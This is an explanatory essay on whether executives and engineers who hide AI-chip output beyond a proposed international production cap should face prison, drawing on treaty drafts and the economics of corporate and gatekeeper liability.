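# Personal criminal liability for semiconductor executives and engineers who run undeclared production

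## What is undeclared chip production, and who could be punished for it?

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amount of arithmetic needed to train and run artificial intelligence. Factories called fabs make these chips on thin silicon discs called wafers, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Several groups that worry about the dangers of AI want governments to agree on a production cap, a yearly limit on how many AI chips the world's fabs may make, with inspectors to check compliance. Undeclared production would be any chips that a fab makes beyond the cap or leaves out of its declaration, the signed output report it owes the inspectors.

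No cap on chip production is in force, so any view on how to enforce one has to rest on experience from other fields. Companies that break rules of this kind usually pay a fine. Prison terms or industry bans for the people who order or hide the extra output might deter cheating better, but that remains an open question.

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, called on the United States and China to slow AI development together, but both presidents rejected the idea (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The two governments have since agreed on a more limited step, a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also share the view that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, as Udinmwen reported in late November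 (2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Why some people want a cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed draft. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, and sets out a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty covers chips because training a frontier system takes thousands of expensive, specialised ones, which inspectors can count, whereas nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. The supply chain is also concentrated in a few companies. According to the paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90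 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a lithography machine needed to produce them.

The draft treaty would let chip production continue, with inspectors tracking every new chip from the fab to a registered data centre. Article VI, paragraph 7 also allows, but does not require, the treaty's Executive Council to "impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". This is meant to guard against breakout, where a country builds up chips or chip-making capacity as a member, then withdraws and races to superintelligence before anyone can react. A limit would leave room for replacing old chips and for modest growth. The council would initially consist of only the United States and China and acts by consensus, so both would have to agree to any limit.

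Quotas play a larger part in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes slowing the growth of computing power so that regulators have time to work out safety tests. Governments would divide the allowed output among their manufacturers, roughly as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe a moratorium, which amounts to a cap of zero. They reason that the hardware for dangerous AI may not exist yet, because forecasters expect the world's AI computing power to grow a hundredfold by 2030.

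A cap of zero is also easier to check than a higher cap. Satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab has shut down, and Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to checking this way. They judge that inspecting a working fab to confirm that it makes only a permitted number of chips would take significant further effort. Cheating by a working fab is the case that matters for personal penalties.

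Production caps are still a minority idea. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and found caps in two, the MIRI draft and the Al Ramiah plan (which Koopmanschap co-wrote). There are decent reasons to doubt caps. They don't affect existing chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips that already exist. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of AI capability, about threefold each year on the figure Scher and colleagues use, so a cap would become less effective over time unless governments also restricted research.

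Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody today could run a secret fab capable of making frontier AI chips, because such plants are too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, undeclared chips would have to come from a known fab and get past its own staff and probably inspectors too. The offence would then consist largely of falsifying records, and the employees who made the false entries might go to prison.

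### What the drafts have in store for a fab that cheats

A treaty binds governments, so someone who works in a fab would be imprisoned under a national law passed to carry out the treaty, much as the United States passed an act in 1998 to hold American companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The relevant provisions in the drafts are therefore any that require governments to punish people for excess production.

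Article VI of the MIRI draft, which covers chip production, contains no penalty for anyone. Article IX, which covers banned research, requires each country to "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations" from doing it, and to change its statutes where necessary. Scher and colleagues comment that these penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and imprisonment in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as precedent. A footnote raises the possibility of extending crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately pursue superintelligence. Banned research can include advances in how to fabricate AI chips, so an engineer who invents a better way to etch them could face prison, while the treaty doesn't require any government to punish a colleague who uses existing methods to run a thousand wafers over the cap.

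The omission may be deliberate. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring individual semiconductor engineers, but suggest that monitoring the manufacturing companies might be cheaper. They estimate that the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, though far fewer are core technical staff. Their text would not stop a government from adding its own personal penalties.

The MIRI draft's measures for breaches of the production rules mostly target states. Under Article XI, the council can demand closer monitoring, make a country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII covers any state "or other actor" that works toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Its measures range from trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans to sabotage and military strikes as a last resort. A fab executive could conceivably face a visa ban, but only if other governments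 believed the extra chips were part of a superintelligence project. Article X protects employees who report falsified declarations, including from prosecution, and offers them asylum, but the treaty sets no penalty for those who keep quiet.

Al Ramiah and colleagues direct their sanctions at the manufacturer, which could lose its production licence, be fined for exceeding its quota or falsifying data, or be put on a blacklist that cuts it off from lithography tools and design software. They raise the possibility of criminal prosecution for cloud-computing companies that fail to check who their customers are, but not for fabs. *A Narrow Path*, a plan for a two-decade halt that Barnett and colleagues also review, would let national regulators prosecute individuals, but it has no production cap. Koopmanschap and Barten set legal questions aside. So far, no proposal has combined a production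 cap with personal penalties.

### How extra chips could leave a fab unseen

The output of a fab is a matter of multiplication. If the fab releases *W* blank wafers into the line, each wafer has room for *D* chips, and a share *Y* of those chips work, then the fab makes

*W* × *D* × *Y*

working chips. Engineers call the release of a wafer a wafer start and the share *Y* the yield. The size of the chip fixes *D*, and anyone with a ruler can check it. A cheat therefore has to understate wafer starts or yield, or else lose chips from the books at some later stage.

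**Wafer starts.** A wafer spends months in the fab, and software tracks it through each of hundreds of steps. A manager could leave wafers out of the declared log or enter them as something else. The same production lines also make other products, such as smartphone processors, so a batch of AI wafers could carry a phone chip's product code or be logged as an engineering trial. These wafers could still be detected, because the machine that prints the circuit needs a plate patterned for that particular chip, and its own log shows which plate it used. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that fabs record every wafer batch in a tamper-proof ledger, which inspectors would compare with factory output and shipments.

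**Wafer test.** Once the circuits are complete, a tester touches each chip on the wafer with fine probes and marks it good or bad. A fab could hide chips at this stage by recording good ones as scrap. Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, and 80 percent of the chips work, which gives 480,000 working chips. If the fab declares a yield of 70 percent, it reports 420,000 and keeps 60,000 undeclared. This requires no extra material, whereas making the same 60,000 chips through hidden wafer starts would take 1,250 additional wafers a month, plus the gases, electricity and machine time to process them.

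It is also hard to disprove, since companies guard their yields as trade secrets and yields vary, especially in the first year of a new process. Whether a chip counts as good is partly a matter of definition, because chip companies routinely switch off the faulty parts of an imperfect chip and sell the rest.

Article V, paragraph 7 of the MIRI draft partly addresses this problem by counting broken or defective AI chips as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. Applied at the wafer test, this rule would remove most of the benefit of falsely reporting good chips as scrap, because the cheat would also have to fake their destruction, perhaps by presenting the same defective chips twice. But the paragraph is in an article about chips in data centres, and the draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip to a later annex, so it's unclear whether the rule would cover a bare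 chip fresh off the wafer.

An AI chip is of little use without stacks of very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. The 60,000 hidden chips would need 360,000 stacks, at six per chip. Either a memory company would have to leave those stacks off its books, or the chip company would have to claim they were damaged. The memory is probably the hardest part of a large scheme to hide, because a second company also has records of it.

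**Packaging.** A packaging plant then mounts the chip and its memory on a shared base. TSMC dominates this work as well. Some units fail at this stage, and a plant could report working units as failures. It would have to write off the memory along with each chip, so an inspector who knows how expensive the memory is would find a high failure rate odd.

**Final test and shipping.** Finished units get a last test and a serial number. A fab could ship some without a registered number, or label them as samples or customer returns. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that inspectors compare fab records with customs papers and large cloud companies' purchases.

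The table lists who would have to know about undeclared production. It is an inference from how chip companies usually divide their work, because no case has been detected.

| Way of hiding output | People who would have to know | Records that would disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts left out or logged as another product | Production planner, line manager, whoever controls the tracking software | Purchases of blank wafers and gases, machine logs, electricity use |
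| Good chips recorded as scrap | Test engineer, yield analyst, the person who signs off scrap | Count of destroyed chips, yields on similar products |
| Memory stacks kept off the books | Buyer at the chip company, sales and shipping staff at the memory company | The memory company's production and sales figures |
| Packaged units recorded as failures | Packaging manager, quality engineer | Memory and base material used up |
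| Finished chips shipped without a registered number | Final-test and logistics staff, the buyer | Customs papers, the buyer's accounts |

Someone senior also has to decide on the scheme, and someone in finance has to account for the money. The chip's designer would usually know too. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC manufactures them, and a designer that buys whole wafers learns from its own tests how many chips work. But most technicians on the floor could handle hidden wafers for months without knowing they were hidden.

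Anyone who knowingly takes part in undeclared production could also report it. Scher and Thiergart (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking claims about chip production. They also assume that the most dangerous cheaters are well-resourced states. If a government itself orders the extra chips, its courts are unlikely to jail the people who made them, so personal penalties look most useful against companies that cheat for profit without their government's knowledge.

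### Four ways to be guilty

Corporate liability means that the law punishes the company, usually with a fine. An individual who is personally liable can face prison, a fine they must pay themselves, or a personal ban, which bars them from a post, an industry or controlled equipment. The same event can lead to both kinds of liability. For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must also prove a mental element, meaning what the accused intended, knew or carelessly missed.

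Suppose a fab is allowed to make 400,000 AI chips in a year and makes 450,000. A vice-president told the planners to exceed the limit. A test engineer changed the yield records. A compliance director signed the declaration, and a quality manager noticed that the scrap bins were too light but didn't report it.

The vice-president *ordered* the offence. If an email containing the instruction survives, or a witness can confirm it, intention is easy to show. Without such evidence, the vice-president can claim to have asked for better productivity and left the details to others.

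The engineer concealed the production by altering records, which looks like guilt, but may have believed that the company had adopted a stricter quality standard and that the chips now counted as scrap. Under a law that requires knowledge of the cap and of the deception, that engineer would go unpunished, and so would anyone who could convincingly pretend to have believed the same.

Whether the compliance director, who *signed a false declaration*, is guilty depends on what the law requires prosecutors to prove. If they must prove that the director knew the figure was false, companies will have an incentive to keep the signatory ignorant. If a wrong figure is enough, honest people will be convicted, because yield estimates are sometimes off by several points for innocent reasons. A middle course would punish a director who signed recklessly, for instance without ever asking to see the test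 data.

The quality manager did nothing, and failing to prevent an offence is a crime only where the law has created a duty to act. Lawyers call someone in this position a gatekeeper, a person who doesn't commit the main offence but could block it by withholding cooperation. Such a person would often have been only careless, which is a weak reason to send anyone to prison. A busy manager might honestly overlook a light scrap bin.

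## Why punish a person when the company can be fined?

Economists who study punishment usually start from the fine and ask what it fails to do, because prison is expensive and a fine isn't. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, set the pattern by treating lawbreaking as an ordinary choice: people offend if they expect to do better by it than by spending their time on something else. Suppose the offence brings in *Y*, the chance of conviction is *p*, and the punishment costs the offender the equivalent of *f* dollars. On average the offender ends up with

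*Y* − *p* × *f*

and the product *p* × *f* is the expected penalty. Someone who cares only about the average will stop offending once *f* exceeds *Y* ÷ *p*, so the penalty has to grow as detection becomes less likely.

Take an illustrative case with invented figures. A fab starts 5,000 wafers over its limit and gets 60 good AI chips from each, or 300,000 in all. At a margin of $10,000 a chip, the company earns $3 billion. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of catching it, the break-even fine is

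$3 billion ÷ 0.20 = $15 billion

counting any profit the company has to hand back as part of the fine. Below that figure, cheating pays on average. The sum leaves out customers who might walk away and licences that governments might withdraw, either of which would lower the fine needed.

### The case for fining only the company

Becker prefers fines mostly because they cost society less than prison. A fine moves money from the offender to the public, so society loses almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Prison needs guards and buildings, and it wastes the prisoner's time. The United States spent about $1 billion on prisons, probation and parole in 1965, not counting prisoners' lost time. A sensible prison term is also harder to choose than a sensible fine, because the judge needs to know how strongly offenders respond to longer sentences.

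Fines can also reduce spending on policing. If offenders care only about the expected penalty, a government can halve the chance of detection and double the fine without weakening deterrence. Taken to the limit, this reasoning implies that the government should employ hardly any inspectors and impose enormous fines. But Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh.

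In the simplest version of Becker's theory, the fine equals the harm. That is hard to apply to a production cap, because the cap's supporters fear a catastrophe that nobody could price. But if an offence always does more harm than good, Becker's rule, leaving aside the cost of catching people, is to set penalties high enough to eliminate it. That is the more natural aim for a cap, and it means the penalty must exceed the company's gain.

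The usual explanation of how a fine on a company changes what a test engineer does is that the company passes it on. *The Structure of Penalties in Environmental Enforcement* (Segerson and Tietenberg, 1992) works out when that happens. In its model, a worker decides how careful to be, the company decides how much to produce, and the damage from a pollution accident depends on both. If the company can see what the worker does and adjust pay accordingly, it will cut a careless worker's pay by the amount the carelessness adds to its expected fine. A fine equal to the damage then leads both the worker and the company to behave properly.

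In theory, fining only the worker works as well as fining only the company. The worker demands more pay when the company's output exposes them to larger fines, so the company bears the cost and cuts output. Fining each of them for the full damage makes both too cautious. Because companies are cheaper to pursue, Segerson and Tietenberg would fine the company when pay adjusts in this way.

A fine on the company can replace a penalty on the worker only under demanding conditions. The company has to observe its workers or tie their pay to its fines. Pay must also respond to the company's own decisions and be free to change enough, the fine must be set at the right level, and both sides need enough money to pay it. If the company can't base pay on conduct but workers can still demand more for riskier output, the fine should fall on the worker. If pay can reflect conduct but workers can't demand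 more for riskier output, the fine should fall on the company. If pay can't adjust in either way, as under a rigid union contract, both need penalties.

Undeclared production would probably fail to meet several of these conditions. Head office may not know that a plant's yield figures are false. Inspectors might not find the discrepancy until years later, after the engineer has changed jobs, and no company could recover $15 billion from an engineer's salary.

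That last point is also a reason to keep the company fine. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman 1998) surveyed this literature and concluded that company liability makes little difference when the company and the employee can both pay and can bargain easily, but matters more as the harm outgrows the employee's assets. A law that jailed engineers but let the company keep its $3 billion would be a poor one, so the question is whether to add personal penalties to a company fine.

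### What dismissal can't do

Often the worst a company can do to its staff is fire them, and a good chip engineer can find another job. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, built their argument on this limit. In their example, an accident would do $500,000 of harm. It has a 4 percent chance of happening if an employee is careless and a 1 percent chance if the employee takes care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care is clearly worthwhile, because it cuts the expected harm from $20,000 to $5,000. The employee, though, will only bother if it saves them personally more than $2,000. As care lowers the chance of an accident by three percentage points, they must stand to lose at least

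$2,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $66,667

if the accident happens.

In this example, the most the company can do to punish the employee is withhold the year's pay, about $32,000. That is too little to make the employee take care, however much the company itself has to pay out. If the state can also fine the employee $100,000, the employee stands to lose about $133,000, which is enough.

The company gains from this. It has to raise wages to cover the risk of the fine, which costs $1,000 on average, but its expected liability falls by $15,000. Its cost per unit of output drops from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would reduce it to $37,000 by subtracting the employee's fine from what the company owes, because otherwise the company pays for part of the harm twice, once in damages and again in wages.

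They assume that the state can extract more money from an employee than an employer can, because the threat of jail for not paying can push people to borrow from relatives. If fines are still not enough, they add prison, provided it costs society little enough, and only for employees who fell below a set standard of care. Employees would then have a powerful reason to meet the standard, and if courts never made mistakes, nobody would go to prison. But courts do make mistakes, and an employee who fears a wrongful conviction may become uselessly cautious or avoid the job. An honest engineer would have good reason to fear one if yields drifted by several points for innocent reasons.

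Segerson and Tietenberg derived how long the sentence should be under a similar rule. If *B* is what the employee gains by misbehaving, *p* the chance of prison, and *r* the damage to reputation as a fraction of the sentence's cost, the sentence must cost the employee at least

*B* ÷ [*p* × (1 + *r*)]

In this calculation, the sentence needed to deter someone doesn't depend on the harm they would cause. Suppose a test engineer would get a $500,000 bonus for falsifying yields and would have a 10 percent chance of going to prison. If prison wouldn't damage the engineer's reputation, the sentence would have to be as bad as losing $5 million, which is two and a half years for someone who values a year of freedom at $2 million. If the damage to the engineer's reputation were half as bad as the prison time itself, twenty months would be enough.

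Both papers deal with carelessness, which the employer would like to prevent. But an employer who orders undeclared production wants the offence to happen and will use wages to overcome the staff's reluctance. If they are still reluctant, a company with $3 billion at stake can offer a bigger bonus.

### Fines that nobody can collect, or that managers can ignore

*No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) describes a limit on company fines called the deterrence trap. If a company worth $10 million could make $1 million illegally with an 8 percent risk of getting caught, the fine would have to be $12.5 million to deter it. The company can't pay more than $10 million, so threatening it with a larger fine makes no difference.

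Whether a chipmaker could pay a fine large enough to deter it depends mostly on the chance of detection. TSMC made a net profit of more than $30 billion in 2024, so it could survive a $15 billion fine. But if inspectors had only a 5 percent chance of finding the extra wafers, the fine would have to be $60 billion to offset a $3 billion gain. A smaller manufacturer could pay much less.

Courts would probably be reluctant to impose very large fines on a chipmaker. Judges know that, as Coffee pointed out, a fine on a company falls on shareholders and creditors, then on workers who lose their jobs, and sometimes on customers through higher prices. After the American price-fixing conspiracy in electrical equipment in the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550. General Electric paid the most, $437,500, which was about 0.1 percent of its profit. Coffee imagined a company that faces a $25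 million fine and warns politicians, unions and newspapers that it may have to close plants, and TSMC could easily find allies in the same way.

Very large fines also pressure innocent companies to settle. By Coffee's reasoning, a company with a 5 percent chance of losing a $15 billion case would pay up to $750 million to avoid trial, even if its only mistake was a bad yield estimate.

A fine that the company can pay may still matter little to the person who decides whether to break the law. Coffee describes a middle manager who must meet a profit target set by a distant head office. If the manager cheats, there is a 40 percent chance that the company is caught, but a manager who stays honest has a 50 percent chance of being fired. The company would much prefer honesty, but the manager may well cheat. Coffee also cites experiments in which business people took bigger risks in small groups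 than alone, possibly because groups are more optimistic.

Coffee concluded that most corporate crime starts in lower and middle management. A plant manager might well misstate yield figures to meet a target, but somebody senior would have to approve a $3 billion programme. Coffee's description of the company also dates from 1981, and he admitted that it was exaggerated.

In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* (1980), Coffee urged prosecutors to concentrate on the individual decision-maker, but by 1981 he wanted them to pursue the company as well. Prosecutors can use the same evidence, and often the same trial, against both, and defendants who hope for a lighter sentence will testify against each other.

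### The company that would rather not look

A company has to look for cheating before it can punish the employees responsible, and a heavy fine can discourage it from looking. Internal audits prevent some offences, but they also expose others and leave records that investigators can use. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, raised this problem for rules that hold a company liable for its employees' crimes whatever it did to stop them.

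Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has a 10 percent chance of harbouring a secret production scheme if it does no audits, and a 5 percent chance if it does. The audits also raise the chance that the authorities find an existing scheme, from 20 percent to 60 percent. With a $15 billion fine, the company can expect to pay:

- without audits, 0.10 × 0.20 × $15 billion = $300 million
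- with audits, 0.05 × 0.60 × $15 billion = $450 million

The audits halve the cheating, and the company is $150 million worse off for having done them.

Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) favoured high fines, with a reduction for companies that police themselves, though never down to zero. If the company that audits paid a reduced fine of $5 billion, its expected fine would be $150 million and it would want the audits. At a 60 percent chance of detection, a $5 billion fine would also just cancel the $3 billion gain, so the discount needn't make cheating profitable.

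This helps against schemes that the company's leaders don't want. Directors who ordered the extra chips themselves are unlikely to commission an honest audit, so a personal penalty looks more promising for them. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm may discourage it from monitoring its own people. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, collapsed after its prosecution. This risk would matter if governments hired outside auditors to check fab records.

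### What prison adds to the $15 billion fine

Return to the fab with 5,000 extra wafers. A worker who knows about them faces the same 20 percent chance of detection, a 50 percent chance of conviction if that happens, and five years in prison. If the worker would pay $2 million to avoid each year, the expected cost is

0.20 × 0.50 × 5 × $2 million = $1 million

If fifty people have to know about the undeclared production, the company could in principle pay each of them $1 million for the risk of prison. That would total $50 million, less than 2 percent of the gain, so the threat of prison would add little to the company's costs.

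Longer sentences don't change this much. A ten-year sentence would at most double the total compensation, to $100 million, and would probably raise it by less, since people give less weight to distant years. Compensation would use up the whole $3 billion only if each of the fifty people faced an expected cost of $60 million. At a one-in-ten chance of prison, that means a sentence valued at $600 million, or 300 years.

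The profit margin matters more. Much of the profit on an AI chip goes to its designer, so a fab acting alone might make only $1,000 a chip, or $300 million in total. The same $50 million would take a sixth of that.

**The risk premium.** These sums assume that workers care only about averages. Most people would want more than $1 million to accept a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million, and economists call the extra the risk premium. A common way to estimate it is to assume that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each further dollar matters less than the one before. Take a worker with $12 million in all, counting future earnings and the value of staying free. The payment *C*, in millions, that would just persuade this worker to join solves

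0.9 × ln(12 + *C*) + 0.1 × ln(2 + *C*) = ln(12)

and comes to about $1.68 million. The risk premium is therefore $0.68 million. Fifty such workers would cost $84 million, still under 3 percent of the $3 billion.

Some workers would take part for less money. Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a harsher punishment than to a proportionate rise in the chance of conviction, and that the reverse is true of people who enjoy risk. The over-optimistic groups of managers that Coffee describes might join for less than $1 million. Fear of dismissal could make payment unnecessary. If refusing brings a 50 percent chance of losing a job worth $3 million more than the next best one, the worker's expected loss is $1.5 million, compared with $1 million for going along.

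Other workers wouldn't risk prison for any sum. When one of them refuses a role, the company has to find somebody else or give up, and the person who refused now knows about the scheme.

**Headcount.** The fifty are a bigger problem for the company as potential witnesses. If each independently has a 2 percent chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent

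If the 20 percent is the chance that inspectors find the extra wafers unaided, adding the reports raises the overall chance of detection to 71 percent and lowers the break-even fine from $15 billion to $4.2 billion. The cost of compensating the workers rises to about $177 million, but this increase is small compared with the drop in the fine.

| People who know | Chance that each reports | Chance that someone reports | Overall chance of detection | Break-even fine |
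|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 18% | 35% | $8.7 billion |
| 50 | 0.5% | 22% | 38% | $8.0 billion |
| 50 | 2% | 64% | 71% | $4.2 billion |
| 200 | 2% | 98% | 99% | $3.0 billion |

Suppose the largest fine a court would realistically impose is $5 billion. If fifty people each have a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, the expected fine is $1.9 billion and cheating is profitable. If each has a 2 percent chance, the expected fine rises to $3.5 billion and cheating loses money. A report might also arrive before the company had sold all 300,000 chips, which would reduce its profit.

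Personal penalties could help a lot if they made people more likely to refuse to take part or to report violations, but the threat of prison doesn't automatically do that. Someone who has already falsified a month of records has a reason to keep quiet, and a longer sentence strengthens it. If those who report get immunity, a longer sentence instead gives them more reason to come forward. The protection from prosecution in the MIRI draft might therefore matter more than several extra years in prison.

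The shakiest assumption is that the fifty decide independently. Colleagues who trust each other, or who fear the same boss, will tend to stay silent together. If they acted as a group, with a 2 percent chance that any of them reported, the overall chance of detection would be under 22 percent and the break-even fine would rise back to $13.9 billion.

A careful company would also keep the group small. Recording good chips as scrap takes fewer people than hiding whole wafers, and with ten people the chance that someone reports the scheme is only 18 percent. Coffee thought price-fixing was easier to expose than most corporate crime, partly because many employees at dozens of companies tended to know about it. A scheme inside one fab would be easier to keep secret because fewer people would know.

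### If the company pays the employee's fine

Personal penalties deter less when someone else pays them. A company can indemnify an employee by repaying their fine or legal costs, and an insurer can do much the same for a premium. Suppose the law replaced the five years in prison with a personal fine of $1 million. At the original one-in-ten chance of conviction, each worker would expect to lose $100,000. If the company promised to repay the fine, the worker would expect to lose nothing, and the company would expect to pay $5 million for all fifty workers. This would have the same effect as slightly raising the company's own fine.

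Polinsky and Shavell would allow a company to reimburse an employee for personal liability, as long as the employee's liability and the company's together equal the harm. The company and the employee can then weigh the employee's relief from risk against the loss of incentive, and the company has reason to get the balance right. This makes sense for accidents, but when the company instigates the offence, a promise to repay encourages the employee to take part, and legislators would have good reason to forbid it.

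Insurance is less of a worry because fines are typically uninsurable, especially criminal fines for deliberate acts, as Segerson and Tietenberg note. Company law is more permissive about indemnity. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allows a company to repay an employee's criminal fine if the employee acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. This might cover a test engineer who honestly believed the company was applying a stricter quality standard, but it would not cover a vice-president who ordered the extra wafers.

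Legal costs are harder to deal with, because people need a defence before anyone knows whether they are guilty. Suppose a good defence costs $2 million per worker and halves the chance of conviction to 25 percent. The company would expect to spend $20 million on defending all fifty, since it pays only if inspectors detect the scheme. Each worker's expected prison cost falls to $500,000, which reduces the total compensation bill by $25 million. The company saves $5 million overall, and its employees may be less willing to testify against the firm that is paying their lawyers. Becker expected well-paid offenders to spend heavily on lawyers when the punishment is prison, because they have more to lose from a given sentence.

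A company can't serve an employee's prison sentence, but it can compensate the employee for serving one. Paying in advance would leave an unusual entry in the payroll. If the company promised to pay later, no court would enforce the promise, and the engineer in prison would have to trust the company, perhaps under new management by then, to keep paying the family. An engineer whose payments stopped would have a strong reason to tell investigators what they knew.

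## Who inside a fab could stop a secret run, and should they be liable if they do not?

In the fab with 5,000 extra wafers, fifty people know about the scheme, and it can't go ahead without the help of some of them. A vice-president can order the wafers, but somebody has to release them into the line, somebody has to keep them out of the tracking software, and an officer has to sign a declaration that omits them. If the law punished those people for going along, the vice-president might not find enough help.

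Most legal thinking about people in this position goes back to Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman asked when the law should hold people liable for an offence that they neither commit nor mainly profit from, but might have prevented. He called this gatekeeper liability when the person could have blocked the offence by refusing to cooperate. For instance, an accountant who won't approve false accounts can stop a company from using them to sell shares.

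A gatekeeper can refuse to go along with wrongdoing without telling anyone outside the company. An accountant, for example, asks the client to correct the accounts and resigns if the client won't. A whistleblower goes to the authorities or the public. Cunningham (2007), in *Beyond Liability*, distinguishes whistleblowers who report voluntarily without reward, those who share in a bounty, and those with a legal duty to report. One person can be both a gatekeeper and a whistleblower. American auditors must first raise illegal acts inside the company, then tell the securities regulator if the company's response is unsatisfactory. In a fab, a software administrator who refuses to delete a batch from the records is a gatekeeper, and one who also phones the inspectors is a whistleblower. The difference matters because if the administrator only refuses, the company can ask someone else to delete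 the batch.

Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, summarizes Kraakman's distinction between two kinds of gatekeeper. Bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, while chaperones monitor a client over a long relationship. A packaging plant that refuses any chip without a registered number would be a bouncer. A quality manager who reviews yields every month would be a chaperone, and a court would find it much harder to judge whether that manager had done the job badly.

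### When gatekeeper liability works

Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability, which Zittrain quotes. The offence must be serious and one that practicable penalties on the offender cannot deter. The gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to step in. They must be able and willing to stop the offence reliably, whatever the offender wants and whoever else the offender could turn to. The law must be able to get them to detect the offence at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people, such as honest clients who have to put up with suspicious accountants.

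Undeclared production plausibly meets the condition about penalties, since a 5 percent chance of detection would call for a $60 billion fine, which no court is likely to impose. The condition about reliability is much harder to meet, because an offender can look for a gatekeeper who will cooperate.

Suppose a fab has eight production planners, any of whom could release the extra wafers, and each has a 70 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

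1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94 percent

If only two people can alter the tracking software, and each is as likely to refuse as a planner, the chance that at least one agrees is 51 percent. Threatening the two administrators with liability therefore does more to prevent a secret run than threatening the eight planners. But a company that asked the planners one by one would meet about two refusals on average before finding a willing one, and each refusal would leave a witness.

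### What strict liability does to the price

Hamdani (2003), in *Gatekeeper Liability*, pointed out that gatekeepers who face more liability will charge more, and that the higher price may drive away honest clients instead of cheats. Suppose twenty fabs must each hire the same outside firm to certify their output, and one of them is cheating. The firm is strictly liable, meaning that it pays $400 million if inspectors find undeclared production that it missed, however careful it was. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance of finding the undeclared production, the firm's expected loss is $80 million. If the firm can't tell which fab is cheating, it adds $4 million to each fab's fee.

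An honest fab that makes only $3 million more from AI chips than it would from phone chips will switch to phone chips to avoid the extra charge, while the cheating fab, with $3 billion at stake, will pay it. If ten honest fabs leave, the charge for each of the others rises to $8 million, which may push out a few more. Even if the cheating fab were the only one left and had to pay the whole $80 million, that would be less than 3 percent of its gain.

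But Hamdani also wrote that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor. If the firm could identify the cheat by spending $10 million on better checks, it would, and each honest fab would pay only about $500,000 more. Strict liability therefore looks much better where checking works. Checking might not work well enough for yields, which vary for innocent reasons.

The alternative is to hold gatekeepers liable only if they were careless, but they may then try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, lists this among the known flaws of gatekeeper liability. Huang's University of Chicago doctoral dissertation reviews the resulting debate, in which Partnoy, for example, preferred strict liability because gatekeepers were putting too much effort into qualifying for due-diligence defences. An engineer who fears a charge of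 carelessness might likewise produce a thick file of yield reviews without looking for fraud.

Huang's own argument concerns the mix of inspections and sentences. Suppose a software administrator who fails to stop a secret run would get two years in prison, would pay $2 million to avoid each year, and has a 50 percent chance of conviction if inspectors find the wafers. At a 20 percent chance of detection, going along has an expected cost of

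0.20 × 0.50 × 2 × $2 million = $400,000

An administrator who would lose $300,000 in earnings by refusing to go along with a secret run will still refuse if the expected penalty for going along is $400,000. If the government saves money by halving the chance of detection and doubles the vice-president's sentence, the vice-president's expected penalty stays about the same. But the administrator's falls to $200,000, so the administrator goes along.

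A vice-president whom the administrator blocks may also go unpunished, unless attempting undeclared production is a crime. For gatekeepers required to report offenders, Huang finds that longer sentences have mixed effects, because they make offenders more afraid of being reported. A government that relies on long sentences and few inspections should therefore prefer a duty to report to a duty to block.

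### From outside accountants to a company's own staff

Kraakman wrote mainly about outsiders such as accountants and lawyers. An accounting firm has many clients and a reputation worth more than any one of them, whereas a yield engineer has one employer and is hardly known outside the fab. The engineer therefore has much less to lose than the firm by cooperating with a fraud, which is a reason for the law to intervene. But the law is also less likely to succeed, because the engineer has much more to lose by refusing.

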